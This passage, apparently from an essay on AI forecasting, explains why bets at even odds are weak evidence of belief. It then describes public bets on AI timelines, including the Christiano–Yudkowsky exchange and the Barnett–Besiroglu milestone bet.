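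Refusing a bet at even odds is weak evidence of disbelief, because someone who gives the event a 52 per cent chance expects so little profit that the bet may not be worth the risk and the paperwork. Delay widens the range of beliefs at which people refuse. If both sides hand over their stakes for three years and could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the "yes" side needs a probability above 58 per cent and the "no" side needs one below 42. Friends usually keep their money until the end, but then each risks not being paid. If you think there is a one in ten chance that the other person won't pay if they lose, you need a probability of about 53 per cent to accept even odds.

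People who bet in public may have motives besides winning. Vassar's opponent wanted publicity, in part to get people to commit themselves before AI surpassed them at mathematics. Someone who wants attention may accept odds that they would refuse in private. Christiano admitted that he had started with more extreme numbers and that his published one stayed low partly because he wanted to be consistent. He also noticed that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he disagreed with most. This made for a good bet, but people are most likely to be challenged on their worst estimates, so the forecasts they bet on are a biased sample.

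Bets add to scored forecasts because two people arranging a bet look for a question on which they clearly disagree. The survey about 2025 had no question that clearly separated people with short timelines from people with long ones. Bettors also have opposing interests in the wording, so each has a reason to object to a loophole that favours the other.

Christiano wanted "a bigger portfolio of bets", and Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes one way to build one. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu would win if no more than one milestone on a list happened by the end of 2025. The list included olympiad gold, a high score on a programming test, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that drove itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. One easy olympiad paper couldn't decide the bet alone, because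 they could still win if one milestone happened. The gold medal also had to satisfy the IMO Grand Challenge, so the medals of July 2025 arguably didn't count.

Many disagreements about AI can't be turned into bets. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ended the world. Christiano offered to bet on a similar claim, saying there was a 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and Christiano found it "kind of unsatisfying not to pay out until right before the end".
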